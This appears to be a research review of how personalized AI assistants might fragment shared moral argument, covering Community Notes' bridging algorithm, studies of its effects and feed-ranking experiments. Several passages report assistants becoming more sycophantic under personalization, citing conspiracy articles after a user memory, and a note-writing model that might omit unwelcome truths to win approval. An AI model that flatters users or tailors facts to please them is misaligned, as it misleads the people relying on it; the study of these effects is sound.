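# Bridging and cross-cutting exposure designs for personalized assistants

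## The fragmentation that personalized assistants might cause

A personalized assistant is a chatbot whose answers depend on information about the user: notes from earlier conversations, a stored profile, or training on that user's ratings. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI products with such features. Much of this personalization is harmless and useful, since a nurse and a schoolchild asking about the same drug need different explanations. But if people with different values get different facts, arguments and moral reasons on moral and political questions, they may have less shared material to draw on when they discuss those questions with each other. This loss is fragmentation. It is a property of a population, so nobody can detect it by looking at one user, however narrow the answers that user receives.

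Concern that personalization causes fragmentation predates chatbots. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) summarizes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that citizens need to come across opinions unlike their own, and that a diverse democracy needs shared experiences as "social glue". It also gives the sceptics' replies that people do meet information from outside their comfort zones, and that long before the web they could pick a newspaper that agreed with them. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) was an early paper to raise the concern about language models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalization within limits, suggests that chatbots might do more harm than feeds because a feed selects what a person reads, while an assistant also does the analysis and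 synthesis.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger's objection that a personalized moral advisor extrapolates from the user's existing commitments, and so leaves less room for those commitments to develop. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) adds the political condition that the norms such an advisor follows must stay open to public challenge, which is hard to arrange for a norm that appears only in one person's chats.

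### How two users come to get different answers

Memory is the simplest mechanism. The product stores a sentence about the user and adds it to the model's input with each new question, while the model stays the same for everyone. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how one such sentence affects the sources a model cites. In 3,000 trials, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with a fixed set of ten search results for each question. When the memory named a publisher the user likes to read, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory that the user is a Republican shifted citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user is a Democrat had a smaller effect that was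 not statistically significant, and memories of the user's occupation had no significant effect.

A profile can come from a questionnaire or from instructions the user writes, or a model can infer one from the conversation. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested such inference with 7,500 scripted conversations across six assistants. On abortion, the scripted user spent several turns revealing a liberal or conservative view, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), the answers of OpenAI's GPT averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. The other five assistants declined to take a position in 76 to 100 percent of their answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user.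 Assistants can therefore give different answers to users with different politics, but this depends on the topic and, on abortion, heavily on the assistant.

Training on individual ratings goes deeper, because it changes the model's internal numbers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used a method that gives each user *u* a short learned code, which the system places ahead of the user's question:

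*e*(*u*) = *w*₁(*u*)·*V*₁ + … + *w*ₖ(*u*)·*V*ₖ

All users share the patterns *V*, while each person has their own weights *w*(*u*). Training uses pairs of answers that a person has ranked, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It computes this loss with both the person's own code and a generic code, and minimizes α × (own-code loss) + (1 − α) × (generic-code loss). New users get the generic code. Two people who ranked answers differently get different weights, so the model can answer the same question differently for each of them, with no readable description of either person to explain why.

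### Shared arguments, positions and dislike

People often use "polarization" for three things that can change independently. Fragmentation, in the strict sense, means that people see different material. Issue polarization means that they hold positions further apart, and affective polarization means that they dislike the other side more.

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant whether the law should permit assisted dying. There are five common arguments: (1) personal autonomy, (2) relief of suffering, (3) the duties of doctors, (4) pressure on vulnerable patients, and (5) the sanctity of life. Ana's assistant presents 1, 2 and 3, and Ben's presents 3, 4 and 5. Their overlap is the number of arguments both have seen divided by the number at least one has seen, which is one in five. If both assistants then give a common answer presenting 1, 2, 4 and 5, the overlap becomes complete, whether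 that answer replaces the earlier ones (four out of four) or adds to them (five out of five). This can happen without either person changing their mind.

Now suppose Ana is at 8 and Ben is at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each feels 50 points warmer toward their own side than toward the other.

| What happens | Arguments shared | Gap between positions | Gap in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 of 5 | 6 | 50 |
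| Both read the common answer | all | 6 | 50 |
| Each assistant talks its user toward the middle, using only the arguments it had already presented | 1 of 5 | 2 | 50 |
| Each befriends someone from the other side and never discusses the issue | 1 of 5 | 6 | 30 |

The third row is a problem for anyone who measures success by how far people move toward the centre, because Ana and Ben are closer together but no better able to argue with each other. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have a related complaint, that such measures don't show why someone moved. A person who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a short chat may have reconsidered, but may also just be tired or have deferred to a confident-sounding machine.

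Overlap has its own weakness. It counts what people have met, and says nothing about whether they took it seriously.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, even if nobody intended to exclude them. A person whose friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics will hear about every development in opera but could miss the country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, members hear outside voices but have already learned to regard them as dishonest or malicious. The structure protects itself because trusted insiders keep repeating that outsiders deserve no trust.

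Bubbles and echo chambers therefore need different remedies. Cross-cutting exposure, which means meeting views or arguments that oppose one's own, is mainly a remedy for bubbles, where it can supply a missing argument that the person has no prior reason to dismiss. In an echo chamber, the same exposure may make things worse because members have learned to expect hostile-sounding outsiders. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which opposing content that feels adversarial itself increases polarization. For echo chambers, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want the opposing view to be serious enough to challenge the user, without the antagonism that makes people dismiss it.

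A personalized assistant could contribute to either structure. It creates a bubble when it leaves out arguments that its user would not welcome. It also creates a risk that Nguyen describes for search engines and social networks, where people encounter agreement more often than they should and grow too confident. When an assistant has adapted to its user's views, its agreement adds little evidence for them because it is not an independent source.

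One result suggests that personalized assistants might contribute to echo chambers. Hagar also tested a stored memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms. Across the six models, this memory raised the share of answers citing an article with a false claim or conspiracy theory by 6.3 percentage points. The rise came from Anthropic's models, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, which went from 24 to 54 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 6 to 20 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 20 percent, though neither change was statistically significant. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A citation is not an endorsement, and some of these may have been rebuttals, but the memory still changed which sources the user would see.

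### What the trials of personalization measured

Those audits used scripted users. Three recent experiments had real people interact with personalized or opinionated models, but none measured fragmentation across a population.

The longest of these studies, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), is a five-day randomized trial from Google DeepMind. It analysed data from 992 people who talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model had no personal information, another's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and the third's received a summary of a long intake questionnaire. Participants noticed the tailoring, but it made no detectable difference on most outcomes. People in all three groups alike grew closer to the assistant over the week. Personalization did not make them accept impossible suggestions more often, report deeper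 disclosures or regret what they had shared. On the first day, it made them less inclined to take the model's advice.

These findings about individuals are mildly reassuring, but they offer little evidence about shared moral argument. Every outcome concerned one person's dealings with an assistant, and the topic was relationship advice, where a society has no great need for everyone to hear the same thing. The researchers also told the model to use only what participants had stated, without speculating further, whereas Timoneda's audit found that assistants do draw inferences from users' stated views when the topic is politics.

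PRISM-X comes closer to contested matters, since its conversations included one about the participant's values and one about a controversial issue in their community. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of a small open model without knowing which was which: the original, one with personal details in its instructions, one trained on everybody's pooled ratings, and one trained with a code for each person. After the first reply, people chose the individually trained model 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent, the original 22.0 percent and the one with personal details 17.7 percent. On a 0–100 rating, the individually trained model beat the original by 5.78 points and the pooled one by only 1.46.

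If that small margin holds for larger models, a company can win most of the available approval by learning from a diverse crowd, without tailoring to each person. Kirk and colleagues caution that the pooled model may already partly tailor its answers to people who ask about the same things as two years ago, because it has learned what people who ask such questions like. Both kinds of training also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with, validate or flatter its user, and participants rewarded this in their ratings. Nobody compared the arguments that different participants received.

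*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) gives evidence on whether people would want assistants that share their opinions. In the experiment, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or limits on hate speech, with a model instructed to argue for or against it. People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and found it more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. They also thought it was more persuasive, although they changed their own opinions more after talking with a model that disagreed.

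Part of that last result may be an artefact. Anyone who scores high on a noisy questionnaire tends to score a little lower the second time, which looks like movement toward an opponent, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. This problem does not affect the preference for agreement, which could lead to fragmentation because an assistant tuned to please will drift toward its user's side. Eder and colleagues raise the possibility that this drift leaves a population with fewer shared arguments, but they did not test it.

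A direct test would put the same moral question to many real users' assistants, count the arguments that pairs of users have in common, and compare the result with an unpersonalized assistant. *Position* (2026) suggests that companies might not run this test because nearly all product metrics concern a single user's engagement or satisfaction, while collective outcomes such as knowledge fragmentation are at best audited afterwards. It is plausible but so far unproven that personalized assistants cause fragmentation. Assistants do answer some political questions differently for different people, and people like being agreed with, but the size of the effect on the reasons a society shares is unknown.

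### The proposed remedies and how to read their results

Designers have proposed four kinds of remedy. Bridging-based ranking scores a post or answer by whether people who usually disagree with each other value it. A devil's-advocate mode makes the assistant argue against the user's stated view. A Socratic mode makes it ask questions that test the user's reasons, without giving a verdict. The fourth kind presents a coherent opposing moral argument for the user to engage with, and counts understanding as success even if nobody reaches agreement. Most of the evidence on all four comes from US political disagreements and short trials, so applying it to moral argument in general or to years of use requires extrapolation.

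Studies of these remedies usually report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and an effect size (Cohen's *d*) is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 25 points and a treatment raises the average by 5, the effect size is 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person would score higher than about 58% of the untreated group, a shift that would be easy to miss in conversation.

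Akbulut and colleagues calculate effect sizes by dividing by the variation left over after their statistical model accounts for lasting differences between people. That variation is smaller than the ordinary spread, so their effects look larger than the same changes would in a study that divides by the ordinary spread. They planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could have missed a smaller influence of personalization.

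Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap can shrink either because they feel warmer toward the other party or because they feel colder toward their own, so the two ratings are worth examining separately.

The other question is retention, meaning whether people go on using the product. A design that restores common ground does little good if users switch it off. Direct evidence is rare, and studies substitute weaker signs, which form a rough ladder:

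1. approval of a single answer;
2. enjoyment or satisfaction after a conversation;
3. a stated intention to return, or to pay;
4. an actual choice between products;
5. time spent, or messages sent;
6. months of use in ordinary life.

A good result on a low rung does not guarantee one higher up. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings and their hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription agreed on their favourite model 72 percent of the time. Measures of stated preference and measures of behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first, agreed only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent by chance. Completion of a paid study is also no substitute for a result on a higher rung. About one in ten people who began the DeepMind trial dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups, but participants were earning $20 an hour with a bonus for finishing.

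## How Community Notes on X ranks by agreement across a divide

Community Notes lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections and context to one another's posts, and it is the best-documented use of bridging-based ranking. Twitter started it as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, and by June 2026 about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note. Everyone who opens a post sees the same note or no note, without any personalization, so people who disagree have that information in common. X also publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, which has allowed a good deal of independent research.

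### From draft to display

To join Community Notes, a user needs six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). New contributors can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status. They can then propose a note on any post they consider misleading.

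Other contributors rate each proposed note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary readers see a note only after it earns Helpful status. Most notes never do, and stay in a category called Needs More Ratings.

The pilot originally selected a note when at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable. If most raters leaned one way, a note that pleased only them could pass. The company replaced this rule with one that requires approval from people who, as Twitter explained in 2022, "have tended to disagree in their past ratings".

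### The scoring model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind that rule. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*)

The overall mean *μ* reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept *i*(*u*) reflects how lenient this rater is. The factors *f*(*u*) and *f*(*n*) place the rater and the note on a single line that runs from negative to positive. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note intercept *i*(*n*), which is the bridging score, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The software uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, and adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit.

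Take a hundred raters, eighty on one side (factor +1) and twenty on the other (factor −1). Set the mean at 0.5 and every rater intercept at 0. All eighty raters on the larger side approve note A, and all twenty on the smaller side reject it. For the predictions to match, the note's intercept *i* and factor *f* must satisfy

0.5 + *i* + *f* = 1 and 0.5 + *i* − *f* = 0,

which gives *i* = 0 and *f* = 0.5. Note B wins approval from 70 percent of each side, so both 0.5 + *i* + *f* and 0.5 + *i* − *f* must equal 0.7. That gives *i* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.

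| | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Total approval | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.2 | 0 |

B ranks above A on bridging, even though A would win a vote. If another thousand raters on the larger side approved of A, its total approval would approach 100 percent, but its intercept would stay at 0 because the model already predicts their approval.

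Community Notes estimates the personal part of the equation, *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*), in order to set it aside. Recommender systems often use the same equation but keep this product, because it predicts what a particular person will like. The personal codes in PRISM-X serve the same purpose.

### Penalties, thresholds and filters

Most notes in the pilot had few ratings (the median was four), a difficulty the example leaves out. If five people on one side approve a note and nobody on the other side has rated it, a high intercept and a high factor explain the approval equally well. Wojcik and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with regularization, a penalty on large intercepts and factors. The software minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squared intercepts plus 0.03 times the squared factors. The penalty on an intercept is therefore five times the penalty on a factor of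 the same size, so the model attributes approval to viewpoint wherever the ratings allow it.

Whether approvals come from one side or both has a large effect on a note's intercept. With the rater values from the example, five approvals from one side give a note an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.41. If three approvals come from one side and two from the other, the intercept is about 0.48.

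A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be displayed, so neither A nor B would appear. With the mean at 0.5, a note would need roughly 90 percent approval on both sides. Wojcik and colleagues chose a strict standard because they thought displaying a bad note would harm the project's reputation more than missing a good one. Their version ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had too often disagreed with the provisional results, and authors with too many unhelpful notes. This removed about half of all raters.

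X has since added several variants of the model, and it now lets a displayed note's score fall to 0.39 before removing the note. The 0.40 threshold still stands, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026.

The line the equation produces need not be political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked this in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using 1.9 million notes and data on which politicians X users follow in 13 countries. In the United States, 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 95 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. The line matched the main political divide in all 13 countries, most closely in Poland and least in Israel. In Japan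 and Brazil, it partly reflected attitudes to elites as well as the left-right divide.

Community Notes finds agreement across a real divide, but only one divide at a time. A note could appeal to both left and right but still split people by religion, for example, and its score would not reflect that split. This limitation matters more for notes about moral arguments than for notes about doctored photographs, where it matters little.

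### What a displayed note does

Twitter's researchers tested the notes in surveys before measuring behaviour. They showed some users a potentially misleading post by itself and others the same post with a note. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw notes the model had scored highly were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

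In an earlier survey comparing the selection rules, notes chosen by bridging models reduced agreement with the misleading claim by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by supermajority. Republicans also found the bridging notes more helpful than the baseline notes, by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3. Still, nearly 80 percent of Democrats in the 2022 survey called the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

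The company then ran a randomized experiment on the live platform, in which some users could see notes and others could not. Those who could see them were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the flagged posts. This is good evidence about individual decisions, but the experiment cannot measure the effect on a post's total spread, because when one person declines to repost something, that person's followers in either group may never see it.

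Two later studies estimated how displaying a note affects a post's spread. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a difference-in-differences design. They matched posts whose notes were displayed with similar posts whose notes were not, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups. Displaying a note cut later reposts by 61.2 percent. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each of 6,757 posts with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of posts without displayed notes that matched the post's earlier engagement. They found 46.1 percent fewer reposts in the 48 hours after a note appeared.

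Neither study could assign notes at random, and posts whose notes win broad agreement may be more plainly false than other posts. But both studies passed placebo tests, in which a pretend treatment produced no effect, and two different methods both showed a large drop.

The drop in total spread is much smaller, because notes arrive late. Chuai and colleagues estimate a 14.9 percent reduction when reposts from before the note appeared are included, and Slaughter and colleagues estimate 11.6 percent. Chuai and colleagues found that a post took a little over six hours on average to collect half of the reposts it received in its first 36 hours, while the median note took about 18 hours to appear. They estimate that displaying every note two hours after the post was published would have cut total reposts by 52.3 percent.

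Chuai and colleagues also found weaker effects on political posts and on posts from accounts with large followings. Reducing a post's spread doesn't necessarily reduce hostility, either. Mohammadi and colleagues review a study in which displayed notes increased anger in the replies by 13.2 percent and moral outrage by 16.0 percent, with larger increases for political posts. Anger at a person who spread a falsehood differs from dislike of the other party, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a trusted correction reduces affective polarization.

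In the Twitter surveys, people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post's specific claim, but they did not rate the post as significantly less accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that many accepted the correction and still felt that the post expressed some larger truth. If so, a note can give two sides the same fact without changing the moral outlook that made the false claim attractive.

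### How much goes without a note

About one in ten proposed notes appears. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 11.97 percent of notes calling a post misleading appeared, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4 percent of notes written since the start of 2024 did. Mohammadi and colleagues counted posts instead of notes and found that 13.55 percent of posts with a proposed note received a helpful one in the first four years.

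Political disputes do worse than average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes that reached display | All notes that reached display |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39 percent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were displayed. People on the left and the right object to scams about equally. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system, by design, leaves the most polarizing content without displayed notes, whether or not the proposed corrections are true. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, the post with the most proposed notes is Donald Trump's 2023 mugshot with a caption about election interference. None of its 90 proposed notes had reached Helpful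 status.

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 189 posts on X that repeated false claims it had already debunked about the US midterm elections. Thirteen of the posts carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One of the 176 posts without a note presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud and had been up for more than seven months.

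### Is silence the price of trust?

A serious defence of these gaps is that they protect trust in the notes that do appear. If the system displayed notes that only one side accepted, the other side would come to see Community Notes as partisan and stop believing its other notes too.

Some evidence supports ranking notes by agreement across a divide. Bridging outperformed the supermajority rule most clearly among Republicans, the group more inclined to distrust fact-checkers. Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher helpfulness scores reduced reposts more. The notes that pass the ranking also tend to be correct. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate.

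But notes are often missing for reasons other than the real disagreement that the defence assumes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research organisation ISD, reports that only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims it examined about Hurricanes Helene and Milton had a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. These figures suggest that slowness and limited attention also play a part. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed a note for only 12.5 percent of the posts on which users had requested one. NewsGuard's count doesn't show how many of the 176 posts had a proposed note that failed and how many had none.

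The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that tracks online hate speech, came closer to isolating the downside of requiring agreement. It examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which accurate notes existed. X did not display the notes on 209 of them, or 74 percent, according to AP's *Report says crowd-sourced fact checks on X fail to address flood* (2024). The Center chose the posts, so the percentage does not describe X as a whole.

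Poynter (2024) gives a reason not to treat every post without a displayed note as a failure. It examined 166 popular posts about the US election on Election Day 2024, which had 849 proposed notes between them. Only 55 of the posts could be fact-checked, because the rest were opinions or predictions. Twenty-four of the notes reached Helpful status.

Showing no note seems right when a post expresses an opinion, since a system that declared one side's values correct would deserve distrust. It is harder to defend when a post makes a false statement about voting hours. A proper test would lower the display threshold for a random set of readers and measure whether their trust in notes as a whole fell. None of the studies above did this, so it remains unclear how many notes must be withheld to keep readers' trust.

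Better sourcing might get more notes displayed without lowering the threshold. In the United States, 21.3 percent of notes that cited professional fact-checkers were displayed, well above the average. The rate was 26.9 percent for such notes when the model classified their author as right-leaning.

### Biased, strategic and organized raters

A bridging score measures agreement only if raters report what they think. Contributors tend to mark down notes by political opponents. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a simulation study with more than 15,000 artificial datasets in which a small fraction of such raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. The system resists attempts to promote bad notes better than attempts to block good ones. An organized group has to look like people from both sides to force a bad note onto a post, but it may only need to lower approval on its own side to block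 a good one.

CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing suggests the appeal worked, though ratings also shift for ordinary reasons. Journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from the account's Telegram channel and one other channel.

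The platform's incentives may also distort ratings. Since September 2022, contributors have gained standing when their ratings match a note's final status and lost it when they don't. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing the Auditors* that this rewards people for guessing the outcome. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the divide fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained were closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after, the correlation between viewpoint and rating dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

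The same figures could be good news if they mean that raters became less partisan. The change also coincided with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in October 2022 and the wider access that followed, so it is hard to attribute it to the rule alone. However, Alimohammadi and colleagues found that existing users shifted more than newcomers, which fits their explanation. If they are right, some of the agreement that the score detects comes from people on the smaller side hiding their real opinions, which would be a bad outcome for a system meant to find common ground.

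### Who writes the notes

Contributors are volunteers, and most of what they write never reaches the public. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count around 40,000 people writing at least one note a month, and find that the top 1 percent of authors wrote 36 percent of helpful notes since 2024. New authors are staying for less time. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40 percent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 percent of those who started in the second half of 2024.

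People may stop because nobody sees their work. An earlier version of the study by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues reported that publication of a first note raised the retention of new authors by 5 percent. Other papers still cite that result, but the current version no longer supports a firm conclusion. It compares newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose note scored just below it, assuming that only luck separates the two groups. About 69 percent of those just below the threshold wrote again. Publication raised that figure by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the data are consistent with a large increase or with no effect.

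For a short period in May 2025, X accidentally displayed no notes to anyone, and the number of contributors dropped to 57 percent of its usual level. The drop is a further hint that visibility matters to contributors. Many continued anyway, though some of them may not have noticed that the notes were missing.

X opened note writing to AI programs in 2025, but human contributors still rate the notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of these programs now write most of the helpful notes. The programs offset part of the decline in human note writing, which remains far below its earlier peaks.

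Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes a bot that watches for requests about US elections, looks for evidence, and has several models draft and check a note before a person approves it. The bot handles stable facts such as polling hours well. Fresh rumours are harder because reliable information may not exist yet. An accurate, neutrally worded note can still fail to get the ratings it needs, so rating remains a bottleneck even when AI makes notes easier to write.

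Mohammadi and colleagues describe Supernotes, a system that writes notes specifically to win raters' approval. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and drafts several new ones, and a second model predicts how a varied jury of raters would judge each draft. Contributors found the winning drafts significantly more helpful than the best human notes. One worry is that a model trained to win a jury's approval will learn to leave out whatever one side dislikes, including things that are true.

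### Copies on other platforms

Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, basing its ratings on X's open-source algorithm. Meta explained in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) that each note must include one link to a source and that its version does not cover advertisements or private posts. TikTok and YouTube have launched similar features.

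In September 2026, Meta began testing its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step toward replacing its fact-checking programme. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, does not consider notes an adequate substitute.

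The research on X gives some support to that view. The gaps on divisive topics result from requiring agreement, so they should appear on any platform that adopts this requirement, although a lower threshold would shrink them. Notes also do better when they can cite professional fact-checkers, so a platform that drops those fact-checkers while adopting notes may also weaken the notes.

### From shared notes to private answers

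An algorithm can pick out corrections that both sides find useful, and seeing them changes what people believe and share, which is encouraging for people designing assistants. Applying this to a personalized assistant is difficult because bridging requires many people to rate the same item, and an answer written for one user has only one reader. Designers can get around this by ranking a feed of shared posts or by choosing one common answer that people on both sides approve, and both approaches have been tried.

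An assistant also can't stay silent so easily. Community Notes can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, but somebody who asks a chatbot about abortion expects a reply. These disputed cases are also where an assistant's answers are most likely to differ from user to user.

Assistants may draw attention away from the shared notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which engagement with Community Notes declined after X introduced Grok, a chatbot that users can ask about a post directly. The decline doesn't prove that Grok replaced the notes, but if it did, people would be getting individual answers instead of a correction that everyone sees.

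None of this research measured fragmentation. The Twitter surveys come closest, since they found that a note moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction on a particular claim. But they did not measure whether the two groups ended up with more facts or arguments in common overall, and no study followed readers to see whether months of notes changed how they argue with each other. Researchers have mostly counted likes, reposts and notes, which are easy to collect from a platform.

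## What six months of altered social media feeds did

Community Notes uses bridging only to determine whether a post carries a correction. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn have argued for also using it in recommender systems, the software that selects which posts people see. The Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a summary of a report by Ovadya, treats feeds as a system of rewards. Attention on Facebook, YouTube or TikTok can become money and power, so what a feed promotes affects which politicians and journalists succeed. When platforms rank by engagement (clicks, likes, comments and shares), divisive people do well because readers react to them. A chronological feed doesn't solve this, since it rewards whoever posts most. Ovadya would make bridging the default and let the public decide democratically what feeds should reward.

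D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modelled how rewarding engagement can create a feedback loop. Their model divides readers into left, centre and right, and gives each group its own ranking of news articles. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity in the reader's own group and 1 − *λ* in the other groups, where *λ* is the degree of personalization. If the reader also highlights the article, the model multiplies these amounts by 1 + *η*, where *η* is the reward for active engagement. At *η* = 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks. In the model, readers with extreme views highlight more often, so their choices come to dominate what moderate readers see.

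In an experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, strong personalization combined with a strong engagement reward led people to click on more extreme and more divided news than a neutral ranking did. The researchers measured what people read, not whether they became more hostile.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternative feeds on real platforms for longer than earlier experiments had. They randomly assigned 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five new algorithms or the platforms' ordinary ranking. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election and its aftermath.

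### Five ways to rebuild a feed

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts and sent them to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server, unchanged but with the same delay, so nobody could identify their group from the speed of the page. A panel of judges picked three of the algorithms from a research competition. The team chose the other two, which use classifiers made by Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study.

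*Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal stories, affinity (shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores came from Jigsaw's Perspective API, whose experimental classifiers were trained on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. This is a looser notion of bridging than the one in Community Notes, because it rewards a constructive tone without checking whether people on both sides approve of the post.

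*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity covers insults, threats, identity attacks and toxic language in general. Suppose a calm comment scores 0.6 on bridging and 0 on both penalties, while a heartfelt but furious one scores 0.8 on bridging and 0.5 on both penalties. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the furious comment first. With the penalties, the furious comment's score drops to 0.3 and the calm comment ranks first. Both algorithms moved the average item by about 15 places in a list of 50.

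*Diverse Approval* came closest to the Community Notes criterion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, so one scoring 5 and 2 failed. The lower score determined a post's priority. The algorithm replaced posts about political or social issues with posts that passed, and added more if such posts made up less than 15 percent of the feed. No human raters took part, and the team did not systematically check the model's estimates.

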